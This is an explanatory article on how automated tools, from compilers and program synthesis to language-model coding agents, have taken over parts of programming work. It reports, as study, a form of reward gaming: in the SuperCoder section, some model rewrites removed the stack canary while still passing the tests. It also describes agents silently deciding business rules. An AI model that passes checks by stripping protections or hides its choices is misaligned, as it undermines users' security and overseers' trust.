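# Automated software engineering tools and their growing share of programming work

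## What programming work consists of

Automated software engineering tools are programs that do part of the work of making and maintaining other programs. Programmers have used them since the mid-twentieth century, when the first compilers turned readable instructions into the numeric codes that a processor runs. Later tools restructured code, searched it for errors and tested it. The newest ones use language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text, including code, and can generate it on request. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it has finished a task.

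The share of programming these tools have taken over depends on what counts as programming. For many professionals, typing code is a modest part of the job, though it is what people outside the trade tend to picture.

### One small change, from request to release

Suppose the owner of a web shop wants to give ten percent off orders of €50 or more. The programmer still needs to know several things. Does the €50 include shipping? Can a customer combine the discount with a voucher? If a customer returns one item and the rest comes to €40, does the discount lapse? The answers make up the specification, which states what a program must do but not how. Small shops rarely write one down in full, so the programmer often answers many of the questions alone and learns later which ones mattered to the owner.

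The programmer then reads the source code, the text of the program that people or tools write and edit, to find where the shop computes the price. In an older shop, the checkout page, the invoice and the refund form may each contain their own copy of the calculation. A careful programmer merges the copies before changing the calculation. Programmers call this refactoring, which means changing the structure of code without changing what the program does.

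Next comes the edit itself. Suppose the shop runs on Java, which is a high-level language, meaning a programming language that hides machine details such as registers (the processor's own small storage slots) and memory addresses. With all amounts in cents, a first attempt might look like this:

```
int amountDue(int goods) {
    if (goods > 5000) {
        goods = goods * 0.9;
    }
    return goods;
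}
```

The programmer runs this code through a compiler, a program that translates source code into another language, usually machine code. The Java compiler rejects it because the variable `goods` holds a whole number of cents, and multiplying a whole number by 0.9 may not give a whole number. For example, ten percent off €50.05 leaves 4,504.5 cents. The error message identifies the line. The owner was also never asked whether the shop or the customer should get the half-cent.

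Once the programmer has picked a rounding rule, the code compiles and testing can start. Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. An order of €60 correctly comes out at €54, but an order of exactly €50 comes out at €50. The owner wanted the discount from €50 upwards, and the code gives it only above €50, so the program has a bug, an error that makes it behave differently from what its makers intended. Debugging means finding the cause and removing it. Finding it can take an afternoon even when the fix is a single character, as it is here, where the programmer only has to add an equals sign after the `>`.

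In many companies, programmers cannot release a change on their own. They submit a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes, and wait for code review, in which a person or tool other than the author reads the change and approves it. A good reviewer might notice that a refund form still uses an old price. Reviewing is tiring, especially when a machine wrote the code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding.

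After approval, a person or an automated script releases the new version by copying it to the shop's servers, then watches for failures. Maintenance continues for as long as the shop exists. The tax rate may change, the owner may want to exclude gift cards, or a customer may discover that one can order for €50 and cancel most of it. Each of these requires a programmer, often one who has never seen the code, to repeat the sequence from the start.

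### How much of the week goes on writing code

For *Today was a Good Day*, Meyer, Barr and colleagues collected 5,971 survey responses from professional developers at Microsoft about how they had spent their time. The survey ran for four months and covered the previous workday, according to a summary by DX, a company that studies developer productivity. Russo, Hanel and colleagues (2021), in *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, reprint the breakdown for a typical day: 17% coding, 15% meetings, 14% fixing bugs, 10% email, 8% testing, 8% breaks, 5% code review and 3% specification. Developers spent more time fixing bugs and testing than coding, which is consistent with the computer scientist David Parnas's 1985 remark that people spend at least as long testing and correcting a program as they spent writing it.

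On days developers considered good, DX notes, they spent about half an hour more reading and writing code and about half an hour less in meetings and other joint work. But Meyer and colleagues found that meetings and interruptions were unproductive only during development phases. They were common and constructive during planning, specification and release. This makes sense because developers have to ask other people what the software should do.

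Three later surveys allow a comparison. In April 2020, Russo and colleagues asked 192 engineers working from home for many companies about the same fifteen categories, and asked them again two weeks later. In June and July 2024, Kumar, Goel and colleagues again surveyed developers at Microsoft for *Time Warp* (2025). Of the 6,000 developers they invited in India and the United States, 484 reported their hours over the last five workdays. For *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues asked developers at two Californian sites of the business software company SAP to estimate how they spend a regular week, and got usable answers from 21.

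| Survey | Writing code | Meetings | Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | 17% | 15% | 14% |
| Russo and colleagues, first round | 18% | 8% | 10% |
| Russo and colleagues, second round | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 11% | 12% | 9% |
| Brandebusemeyer and colleagues | 29% | 17% | 14% |

Estimates of coding time vary partly because surveys list different activities. Kumar and colleagues offered sixteen, including designing new systems, refactoring, setting up the development environment, and security and compliance. Developers given a shorter list might have counted time spent on any of these as coding. Microsoft was also conducting a security push at the time. The choice of statistic matters too. *The AI-Native Developer* also draws on a survey of 484 developers and shows the same comparison of actual and ideal weeks, but it gives an average of 14% for writing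 code. The 11% figure comes from a box plot, so it is probably a median.

Engineers also differ widely in how much of their time they spend coding. In the first round of Russo and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of that share was 17 percentage points, nearly as large as the mean, with some engineers hardly coding that week and others doing little else.

All of these figures rely on memory. Software.com instead monitors activity in code editors, and Dubach cites its finding that the median among 250,000 developers was 52 minutes of coding a day, or about 11% of a 40-hour week. The company's *Global Code Time Report* estimates that developers spend another 41 minutes a day in the editor on tasks such as reading code, reviewing pull requests and browsing documentation. The method of measurement has long affected the results. Meyer, Fritz and colleagues note that Perry and colleagues,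 using diaries and observation, found that developers spent most of their time coding, while Singer and colleagues, who also used statistics on tool usage, found that they spent most of it reading documentation.

Before coding agents, the share seems to have been between a tenth and a fifth of the working week. The SAP figure is higher, but it is based on only 21 people's estimates, which is weak evidence compared with the rest.

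That range may no longer hold. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers who used AI assistants, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. Among participants, 82% felt that they spent less time writing code. Part of the effort had moved to directing the assistant, judging its output and correcting it, which the paper proposes calling "supervisory engineering work". These findings are the perceptions of volunteers recruited largely through professional networks, and they predate most of today's agents.

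Better measurements are hard to get because writing code no longer takes up a clearly separate part of the day. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, timed developers' tasks but concluded that the timings were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. When a developer reads one agent's output while three others work, it is unclear which task the time should count towards. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, now average 20 hours a week with it. That is half of a normal working week, far above any figure for coding in the table, but it includes time spent deploying software, analysing data and writing documents.

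### Why "automatic programming" has no fixed meaning

People have proposed automating programming before. In 1985, Parnas considered whether anyone could write reliable software for a planned American missile defence system. One proposed remedy was automatic programming, in which people would write only the specification and a computer would find the program. Parnas had heard this idea throughout his career and traced it to a paper Saul Gorn wrote in the 1940s.

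Gorn concluded that automatic programming was feasible at a time when programmers punched their own programs onto paper tape. His proposed system would let a programmer write a short code such as CLA, and the computer would punch the right holes. Today this is called an assembler, a program that translates such abbreviations into machine code one by one, and people no longer think of it as doing the programming. The term "automatic programming" later came to mean translating languages such as Fortran and ALGOL, in which one line could stand for many machine instructions. Parnas concluded that the term had always been a "euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available".

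The entry *Automatic programming* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, which describes the field in the 1970s, starts with the translation of algorithms (step-by-step procedures for solving problems) into machine code. It then moves to the synthesis of the algorithm itself from a compact description of the problem. *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, an early paper from the research institute SRI, lists assemblers, compilers and optimisers as programs that were already taking over programming tasks from people. Programmers still designed the algorithms, but the paper predicted that computers would take over that task too.

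Work that a machine does reliably soon stops counting as programming, so any figure for the share of programming that is automated depends on the date of the baseline. Suppose the code for a discount takes ten lines of Java, which compile to two hundred machine instructions. Around 1950, a programmer would have chosen those instructions and assigned the memory locations by hand. If a person types all ten lines and a compiler translates them, the automated share is 100% by the 1950 standard but zero by the 2020 standard, when the work meant writing the Java. If a language model writes seven of the lines, the share by the 2020 standard is 70%. If programmers later stop counting typing Java as programming, as they have with punching tape, those seven lines will drop out of the count too.

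The time-use surveys also omit translation into machine code, which is in neither the fifteen activities listed by Meyer and colleagues nor the sixteen listed by Kumar and colleagues. This work once filled much of a programmer's day, but no developer would now think to report it.

Plain English is in one respect the next higher-level programming language. Parnas pointed out that when the input to a program-generating system describes an algorithm, writing that input is programming, and people who give an agent minute instructions are doing much the same. But the definition of Java fixes what each line does, so a Java program will calculate the same price for the €50.05 order whichever correct compiler is used. Two runs of a language model on the shop owner's sentence may produce programs that calculate different prices, because the sentence contains no rounding rule and the model has to supply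 one.

### Actions, checks and decisions

It helps to separate what a tool can take over into actions, checks and decisions.

Renaming is an action. If a programmer asks to rename `amountDue` to `priceToPay` throughout the shop's code, the request fully determines the result, and a tool can make the change in every file with fewer mistakes than a person would. Compilation is also an action, on a far larger scale. The compiler has to choose registers, but any choice that preserves the program's behaviour is acceptable, and hardly anyone asks to see it.

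A check reports whether code breaks a rule, without changing the code. The compiler rejected `goods * 0.9` after checking for a type error, a mismatch between the kind of value an operation produces and the kind its place in the program allows. Such a check finds only violations of its rule. Java has no rule about orders of exactly €50, so the compiler accepted the wrong comparison. If the programmer had typed the shorthand `goods *= 0.9`, the compiler would have accepted that too, and the program would have dropped the half-cent without any message.

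Code review is a check with much looser rules, but companies have begun to give it to tools. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

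A decision is a choice between outcomes that differ for the people who will use or pay for the program. Which way to round is a small decision, and whether the discount covers shipping is a larger one. Whether the shop should offer a discount at all has to be decided first. Traditional tools mostly left such choices to people, sometimes by stopping until somebody had made them, as the compiler did at the half-cent. A coding agent that receives the owner's one sentence may stop and ask. It may also choose a rounding rule and a voucher policy itself and return a finished change that compiles and passes its tests. The owner will then learn of those choices only if someone reads the code or a customer complains.

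## High-level languages and compilers

Compilation is the oldest large piece of programming work that people have handed over almost completely. The easiest way to see how much work a compiler does is to follow one line of code through it. Suppose the web shop adds 20% tax to an order, with every amount in whole cents:

```
total = price * count + price * count / 5;
```

### From a formula to machine code

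The compiler first splits the line into names, numbers and symbols, then works out which of them belong together, a step called parsing. Multiplication and division come before addition, so the result is a tree with the `+` at the top, the product on one branch and the division on the other. An assembly programmer had the formula only on paper and worked out the order of operations by hand. The first compiler for Fortran, IBM's language for scientific calculation, worked out the order by giving every operation a level number. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957) explains that these numbers were chosen so that carrying out the operations in order of level produced the right sequence.

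From the tree, the compiler produces intermediate code, a list of small steps that does not yet depend on any particular processor. Each step performs one operation, and invented names hold the partial results:

```
t1 = price * count
t2 = price * count
t3 = t2 / 5
total = t1 + t3
```

Assembly programmers had to find a place for each partial result themselves and remember what they had put where.

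Next comes optimisation, which means rewriting the code to run faster or take up less space without changing its results. Here two steps compute the same product, so the compiler drops one of them. With more readable names, this leaves:

```
goods = price * count
tax = goods / 5
total = goods + tax
```

The 1957 Fortran compiler could already spot repeated calculations that a programmer coding by hand would have had to notice. Given a formula for the root of a quadratic equation in which B/2 appeared twice, it produced code that computed B/2 once.

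The intermediate code uses as many names as it likes, but a processor has a fixed number of registers. Register allocation decides which value sits in which register at each moment. On a processor with two registers, the result might be:

```
load  R1, price
load  R2, count
mul   R1, R1, R2
div   R2, R1, 5
add   R1, R1, R2
store R1, total
```

In the last step, an assembler turns these lines into numbers. On an ordinary PC processor, for example, the instruction that adds the register `ecx` to the register `eax` is the pair of bytes 01 C8 in hexadecimal. Before assemblers, programmers looked up these codes in a table and worked out the memory addresses of `price`, `count` and `total` themselves.

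### Sharing out the registers

A processor can use a value in a register immediately but often has to wait for one in memory, so poor register allocation can make a program much slower. According to Lighterra's *Register Allocation*, John Cocke of IBM recognised as early as 1971 that allocating registers closely resembles colouring a graph. Chaitin (1982), in *Register Allocation & Spilling via Graph Coloring*, described a working graph-colouring allocator for an experimental IBM computer with 32 registers. Its designers wanted the computer to complete one instruction per cycle, and Chaitin's later *Retrospective* describes keeping values in registers as crucial to that goal.

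A graph here is a set of dots, some joined by lines. Each dot stands for a value in the program, and a line joins two dots if the program still needs one value when it computes the other. Each colour stands for a register, and the compiler has to colour the dots so that joined dots have different colours.

A program has three variables, `goods`, `tax` and `total`, and two registers are available. The program still needs `goods` when it computes `tax`, so a line joins those two. If the shop also prints the tax on the invoice after working out the total, the program still needs `tax` when it computes `total`, so a second line joins `tax` and `total`. Nothing uses `goods` once the total exists, so no line joins `goods` and `total`, and they can share register R1 while `tax` takes R2.

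On a large program, a search guaranteed to find a colouring whenever one existed could take far too long, so Chaitin used a shortcut. If a dot has fewer neighbours than there are colours, a colour will always be left over for it, whatever its neighbours get. The compiler can therefore set that dot aside and colour the rest first. In the example, `goods` has one neighbour and there are two colours, so the compiler sets it aside. That leaves `tax` with only one neighbour, so the compiler sets it aside too, which leaves `total` with none. The compiler then puts the dots back in reverse order and gives each one a free colour.

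If the invoice instead prints the goods amount and then the tax, and later lines use the total four times, every pair of values overlaps. The dots then form a triangle, and two colours are not enough. The compiler has to keep one value in memory and reload it when needed, which is called spilling. To estimate how much spilling a value would slow the program, Chaitin's compiler counted the places where the program computes or uses it, with extra weight for places inside loops. That gives 4 for `goods`, 3 for `tax` and 5 for `total`. The compiler divides each count by the value's number of neighbours, which is two for all of them, and spills the value with the lowest result, `tax`. Because a spilled value still briefly needs a register whenever the program computes or uses it, the compiler then rebuilds the graph and tries again. Chaitin reported that this usually worked quickly and that thousands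 of programs, including the compiler itself, had gone through it.

### Fortran and the case for compiled code

Fortran's designers had faced a smaller version of this problem 25 years earlier. IBM's 704 computer had three index registers, which programs used to step through lists and tables. Few programmers in 1954 believed that a machine could manage the registers as well as a person.

John Backus, who led the project, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that programmers were convinced that efficient programming "was something that could not be automated". They had evidence for this, since the automatic programming systems of the time slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten. These systems mostly provided floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large, very small and fractional numbers and which the hardware lacked. Programs spent so long in the floating-point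 routines that inefficient code elsewhere made little difference to the running time. The 704 had floating-point arithmetic built in and performed it about ten times as fast, so inefficient code would now account for much of the running time.

The economic case for automation was strong. Programmers cost a computer centre at least as much as the computer did, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the machine's time, so programming and debugging could account for three quarters of the total cost. But Backus and his colleagues believed that customers might well reject Fortran if it turned ordinary scientific programs into code that ran only half as fast as hand-written code. They therefore treated the language as the easy part and put their effort into the compiler. When they visited customers in late 1954 and early 1955 to describe Fortran, most listeners did not believe them. They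 also said the compiler would be ready in about six months, but it took more than two years.

Much of the effort went into loops and tables. To find the entry in row I and column J of a table, a simple compiler calculates its memory address with a new multiplication each time. People writing code by hand usually added a fixed number to the previous address instead. The Fortran compiler analysed a program's loops to find where it could do the same. To assign index registers, it first produced code for an imaginary 704 with an unlimited number of them. It then simulated the program's course with random numbers to estimate which parts would run most often, and allocated the three real registers to the busiest parts first. Backus recalled that the compiler often astonished the team by rearranging calculations in efficient ways they would not have thought of.

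Backus's 1958 paper *Automatic Programming* says that users found Fortran programs about as fast as hand-written ones. *FORTRAN*, by Backus and Heising (1964), adds that this held only if the user wrote loops with Fortran's DO statement and avoided wasteful steps in the source code. Both are summary judgements from people at IBM, given without a table of timings. Customers' behaviour is better evidence, because they paid for any slowness in expensive machine time. In April 1958, a year after Fortran's release, a survey of 26 IBM 704 installations found that more than half used it for most of their problems.

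Programmers also wrote far less code with Fortran. Backus and colleagues describe one job in which a programmer who had taken a one-day course wrote 47 Fortran statements in four hours, and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first run gave wrong output, so the programmer traced the error to one statement, corrected it and compiled again. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days before any debugging. Backus and colleagues warn that a single case chosen by a system's makers is seldom a good measure. Across their early programs, each statement produced between 4 and 20 machine instructions. By 1958 the average was 7 instructions per statement, and Fortran was producing more than half of the instructions for about sixty installations of the 704.

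### Garbage collection

Languages later automated a second kind of bookkeeping, memory management. When a customer opens a basket in the web shop, the program reserves some memory to hold it. In C, the programmer has to write an instruction to release that memory for other uses. If the program releases it too early, another part of the program may overwrite the basket while the checkout is still reading it. If the program never releases it, abandoned baskets accumulate in memory until the program slows down or crashes.

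John McCarthy, who designed Lisp in the late 1950s, automated the task of reclaiming unused memory. When memory ran short, the Lisp system started from the variables the program was using, followed every reference from one piece of data to the next, and marked whatever it reached. The program could never use the unmarked data again, so the system reclaimed that memory. This technique is called garbage collection, and Java, Go and JavaScript all depend on it. According to McCarthy's 1960 paper on Lisp, one collection took several seconds, and the program stopped until it finished.

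Newer collectors do much of their work in short steps, but they still need time and spare memory. Hertz and Berger measured the trade-off between the two in *Quantifying the Performance of Garbage Collection vs. Explicit Memory Management* (2005). They ran a set of Java programs with garbage collection, then simulated the same programs with explicit instructions to release memory, which they placed using a record of an earlier run. The best collector was as fast as explicit release when it had five times as much memory as the explicit version needed. It was 17% slower on average with three times as much, and nearly 70% slower with twice as much. Programs slow down when there is less spare memory because the collector has to run more often. This is still true, although the exact figures are two decades old.

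Programmers also kept some responsibility for managing memory. A garbage collector cannot reclaim data that the program can still reach but will never use, so if an online shop's program keeps every old basket in a list, memory will fill up just as it would in C.

### How much programmers gained

The most quoted estimate of the productivity gain from high-level languages comes from Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Brooks wrote that most observers credited these languages with at least a fivefold gain, and argued that no later tool would match it. He was reporting opinion, but his earlier book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) shows roughly where the number came from. Programmers on the Multics operating system each produced about 1,200 finished lines of the high-level language PL/I per year. Programmers on OS/360 produced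 somewhat fewer lines, in assembly language. Each PL/I line did the work of three to five assembly instructions, so if people write a similar number of lines in either language, they get several times as much done in PL/I. But the comparison is between two systems built by different teams, and it measures achievement in lines of code.

When Fortran was new, the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract, kept records of programming time and of machine time spent on debugging. Backus reported in 1958 that a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with Fortran as with assembly language. IBM had hoped for less than a fifth. The saving was also smaller than the sevenfold reduction in statements might suggest, perhaps because working out what to calculate took as long as before, although the two averages may not cover the same programs. The company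 also did not assign jobs to languages at random, so Fortran may have been given the jobs that suited it best.

Lutz Prechelt's *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages* (2000) comes closer to an experiment. It compared 80 programs written to the same requirements for turning telephone numbers into words from a dictionary. Programmers working in Perl, Python, Rexx or Tcl took at most half the time of those working in C, C++ or Java, and their programs were about half the length. But the C, C++ and Java programs came mostly from students in a supervised study, while volunteers from the internet wrote the others and reported their own hours. Differences between programmers using the same language were also about as large as differences between languages. And all seven are high-level languages, so the study doesn't measure how much programmers gained by moving from assembly to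 a high-level language.

A gain of several times is therefore plausible for coding and debugging in the 1950s, but there is little evidence for a factor of exactly five. A direct test would require paying comparable teams to write the same large program in both kinds of language.

### Fixed rules, bugs and a proof

An optimiser mostly applies rewrite rules that people have written. In LLVM, a set of compiler components that many languages share, a part named InstCombine replaces short patterns of instructions with simpler ones. This is called peephole optimisation because the compiler looks at only a few instructions at a time. If no rule covers a pattern, the slow version stays. Developers then report a missed optimisation, usually with a tiny example and the form they expected. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) turned 19 such cases into a test in which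 coding agents must add a rule that is correct and worthwhile.

Correctness is the harder requirement. In the tax example, `goods + goods / 5` appears to equal `goods * 6 / 5`, and both round the same way. But a Java variable of this type cannot hold a value above 2,147,483,647. For an order of €4 million, or 400 million cents, multiplying by 6 exceeds that limit and gives a wrong result, while the original line gives the right total. The compiler cannot rule out such an order, so it must leave the original line unchanged.

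People make mistakes with much simpler rules. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, a paper on how to make compilers faster and more reliable, said at first that −a + −b could become −(a − b). A reader of the blog post announcing it pointed out that the correct form is −(a + b). If a and b are both 1, the original expression gives −2 and the faulty rule gives 0. A compiler with a mistake like this could silently generate wrong code for every program that contains the pattern.

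Compilers themselves contain bugs. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. It avoids constructs whose meaning the C standard leaves open, because compilers may legitimately treat those differently. Each generated program ends by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If they differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so the researchers didn't need to know the correct answer in advance. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tried crashed on some valid programs and produced wrong code for others without warning.

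One partial exception was CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues. It comes with a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code it generates behaves as the source program prescribes. The proof depends on correct descriptions of the C language and the processor. Csmith found errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, but it found no wrongly compiled code in the version under development in early 2011 after about six years of processor time. Leroy reported in 2009 that CompCert's output ran about 12% slower on average than that of the widely used compiler GCC at its second optimisation level.

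### Searching for better code

A program can also search directly for the fastest code instead of applying rules. In 1987, Henry Massalin described a "superoptimizer" that tried every possible sequence of machine instructions, starting with the shortest. It ran each candidate on a few inputs, which quickly eliminated nearly all the wrong ones. One sequence it found computes the sign of a number (1, 0 or −1) in four instructions, where ordinary code would test the number and jump. The sequence uses the carry, the bit left over from one addition or subtraction, in the next one. The number of candidates grows exponentially with length, so such a search is practical only for very short pieces of code.

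Later systems searched more selectively. STOKE, from 2013, makes random changes to an instruction sequence, uses tests to guide the search, and validates the result. Google DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, to find a routine that sorts three numbers with 17 instructions instead of 18. Even a saving this small is useful because programs run sorting code an enormous number of times, and LLVM's standard C++ library adopted AlphaDev's routines.

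Language models extended the search to longer programs. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) collected 8,072 programs averaging 130 lines of assembly, all of which GCC had already optimised at its third level, higher than the one in Leroy's comparison. They trained a small model to rewrite the programs, with a reward equal to the speed-up, or zero if the rewritten version failed any test. On 200 programs kept out of training, 95% of the model's versions passed all tests, and the average speed-up was 1.46 times. Taking the best of eight attempts raised the average to 1.93 times.

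These gains should be treated with some caution. The source programs were programming contest entries, which their writers had little reason to tune further. When Wei and colleagues examined rewrites by another model, Claude Opus 4, they found that some had removed the stack canary, a value that helps a program detect when an attacker has overwritten its memory. Such a rewrite passes the tests and may run faster, but it lacks a protection the compiler added on purpose. SuperCoder also needed GCC's output to start from. When it received only the C source code, none of its output compiled.

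Tests are a weak safeguard when a system earns its reward by passing them. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the GPU routines that one automatic optimiser had accepted. Ye, Ghai and colleagues instead required a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write a faster version of a function and prove that it returns the same result as the original for every valid input. The code and proof had to be in Lean, a language for writing both, and Lean's proof checker had to accept the proof. The original function serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one.

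The agent succeeded for 156 of 189 small functions. It made some of them thousands of times faster by finding a better algorithm, which a peephole rule cannot do. One function looked for the longest rising sequence in a list by trying every combination, and the agent replaced this with a table of partial answers. The median speed-up was only 1.12 times, however, and an earlier study had measured an average "speed-up" of the same size between identical programs. Timing noise could matter at that size, so Ye and colleagues timed old and new versions in alternation, nine times each.

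Agents translated existing programs from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean, then optimised parts of 17 of the translations. The optimised functions ran 1.86 times as fast on average, but the whole applications ran only 1.12 times as fast, because they spent most of their running time in code that the agents had not changed. Even after optimisation, the translated applications ran at about a seventh of the speed of the originals.

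The proofs also do not cover machine code. They show that two Lean functions are equivalent, but Lean's compiler turns the faster one into machine instructions, and Ye and colleagues had to trust the compiler to preserve the function's meaning.

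## Generating programs from specifications

A programmer writing in Java or Fortran has to work out the steps that lead to the result, although the compiler chooses which registers to use. In a declarative language, the user describes the result and leaves the steps to the machine. The best-known example is SQL, which programs use to query databases.

### One query, two plans

When a customer calls about order 42, the web shop's program can fetch the order like this:

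```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_number = 42;
```

The line describes the rows the program needs (the star means all their columns) but not how to find them. The database system could check every row in the table. If the shop has created an index (a sorted list of order numbers with the location of each order), the system could instead look up 42 there and fetch a single row.

The system estimates what each plan would cost and runs the cheapest. PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN*, part of the manual of a widely used database system, shows the arithmetic for a table of 10,000 rows on 345 pages, which are the blocks the system reads from disk. Reading one page costs one unit. For an orders table of that size, the estimates would be:

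| Plan | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Read all 345 pages, process 10,000 rows at 0.01 each and check each row at 0.0025 | 470 |
| Look up 42 in the index and fetch one row | 8.30 |

Using the index takes less than a fiftieth of the work of reading the whole table. But if the query covers all orders numbered below 7,000, PostgreSQL reads the whole table, because fetching thousands of rows separately through the index would take more work. PostgreSQL switches methods by itself when the programmer changes only the query's condition.

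Selinger, Astrahan and colleagues described this approach in *Access Path Selection in a Relational Database Management System* (1979), a paper on IBM's experimental database System R. The system's cost formula added the number of pages read to the number of rows retrieved, with a weight to balance disk time against processor time. Some of the inputs were guesses, such as the assumption that a "greater than" condition would match a third of the rows when System R had no way to estimate the number. Selinger and colleagues conceded that this fraction had no particular significance. A bad guess could slow a query but not change its answer, because every correct plan returns the same rows.

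SQL can offer this freedom because the system only has to combine a few operations, such as scanning, sorting and joining tables, that people have already programmed. It cannot invent a new algorithm. Program synthesis is the attempt to generate a wider range of programs from a statement of what they must do.

### Deriving a program or searching for one

Suppose the task is to find the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. A formal specification needs three conditions: the result is at least x, it is at least y, and it equals one of them. Without the third condition, a program that returned the maximum plus one would also satisfy the specification.

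Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger's *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (1980) treats generating a program from a specification as a problem in theorem proving. The system proves that a suitable result exists for every input, in a way that shows how to find it. For example, a specification for the larger of two numbers, x and y, can require a result that is at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The proof has two cases. If x ≤ y, then y meets all three conditions, and otherwise x does. These cases become the branches of the program `if x ≤ y then y else x`. A proof by induction, which settles each case by relying on a smaller one, becomes a program that calls itself.

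A program obtained this way is correct by construction, but the system has to find the proof first, and someone has to supply the facts about the subject that the proof relies on. Alur, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Search-based Program Synthesis*, note that automated tools of this kind proved difficult to build and scale up, and describe an alternative that searches for the program and proves it correct afterwards.

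The user supplies the specification and a grammar, which lists the building blocks the program may use. One component, the learner, proposes a simple expression that gives correct results on a list of example inputs. The other, the verifier, tries to prove that the expression is correct for every input. If it is not, the verifier returns an input on which it fails, called a counterexample. The learner adds this input to its list and tries again. For the maximum, the search might run as follows:

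| Round | Proposed program | Counterexample | Program's result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | x = 0, y = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | y | x = 1, y = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | x = 0, y = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | x + y | x = 1, y = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | if x ≤ y then y else x | none | | |

The sum in round 4 is correct for all three inputs collected by then, although it looks like a strange guess. The verifier in round 5 is a solver for logical formulas with arithmetic. It proves that no counterexample exists without trying out pairs of numbers, of which there are infinitely many. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, describes a version of this run in which the learner went through about 200 expressions but sent only five to the much slower verifier.

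Two hundred expressions is a lot for a one-line function, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the program. If each position in a program can hold any of ten symbols, there are 100,000 programs with five symbols and 10 billion with ten. A computer that checked a billion programs per second would need about 3,000 years to check all 10²⁰ programs with twenty symbols. A grammar excludes the meaningless combinations, but the number of remaining programs still multiplies with every added symbol.

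Solvers therefore try to discard candidates in bulk. If two expressions give the same values on all the examples so far, the learner keeps only one of them for building larger expressions, so in the run above it stored about 80 of the 200. Counterexamples also eliminate candidates. *Program Synthesis*, a University of Washington project overview, estimates that a single input rules out about 90% of the incorrect ones. These methods delay the growth but don't stop it. When Alur, Bodik and colleagues tested three early solvers on generating a function that finds a number's position in a sorted list of fixed length, none succeeded for lists of more than four elements.

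### Holes and examples

One way to make the search manageable is to let the programmer supply the outline. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, describes Sketch, a system in which programmers write a partial program and mark the missing pieces with `??`. Suppose a programmer needs to mark the position of the rightmost 0 in a binary number, so that 01010011 gives 00000100. The programmer remembers that a fast trick exists and roughly what it looks like, but not the constants:

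```
~(x + ??) & (x + ??)
```

In Sketch, the programmer writes a program with holes in it, along with a slow but obvious version that serves as the specification. To isolate the rightmost 0 in a binary number x, for example, the specification is a loop that inspects the bits one by one, and the program with holes is `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`. The symbol `~` flips every bit, and `&` keeps a 1 only where both sides have one. Sketch tries candidate values for the holes and uses counterexamples to rule out wrong ones, and it takes less than a second to fill the holes with 0 and 1. If x is 01010011, flipping it gives 10101100 and adding 1 to x gives 01010100. The only position where both results have a 1 is the third from the right, which is where x has its rightmost 0.

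Some sketches have more than 2³⁰⁰ ways to fill their holes, so Sketch uses a constraint solver instead of listing them all. In a sketch of the AES encryption cipher, it found more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each after trying 600 candidates. Sketch checks the finished program for all inputs up to a chosen size, but larger inputs could still expose an error.

FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that grew out of work by Sumit Gulwani, requires no code from the user. The user types "FreeHafer, N." next to "Nancy FreeHafer", and Excel searches for a short text-processing program that fits the example. One such program takes everything after the first space, then adds a comma, the first letter of the original text and a full stop. The same program correctly turns "Andrew Cencini" into "Cencini, A."

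For "Mary Ann Smith", however, this program would produce "Ann Smith, M.". A program that started after the last space would produce "Smith, M.", and both programs fit the earlier examples. *Program Synthesis*, a survey by Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, lists the ambiguity of what users want and the size of the search space among the field's inherent challenges. A spreadsheet user can look down the column and correct a bad result, but mistakes in most programs are harder to see.

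### English as the specification

A language model can generate a program from a request in English, without a formula or a grammar. It writes code that is likely to come after the request, based on the text and code in its training data, rather than listing candidates in order of size. This lets it produce hundreds of lines where a search would stop at ten. But English has no formal definition against which anyone could verify the result. The model fills any gap in the request, such as the shop's missing rounding rule, with a guess, often whatever similar programs do. Models usually choose each next piece of text partly at random, so a second run may produce a different guess. Removing the randomness would make the guess more repeatable, but no more likely to match what the user meant.

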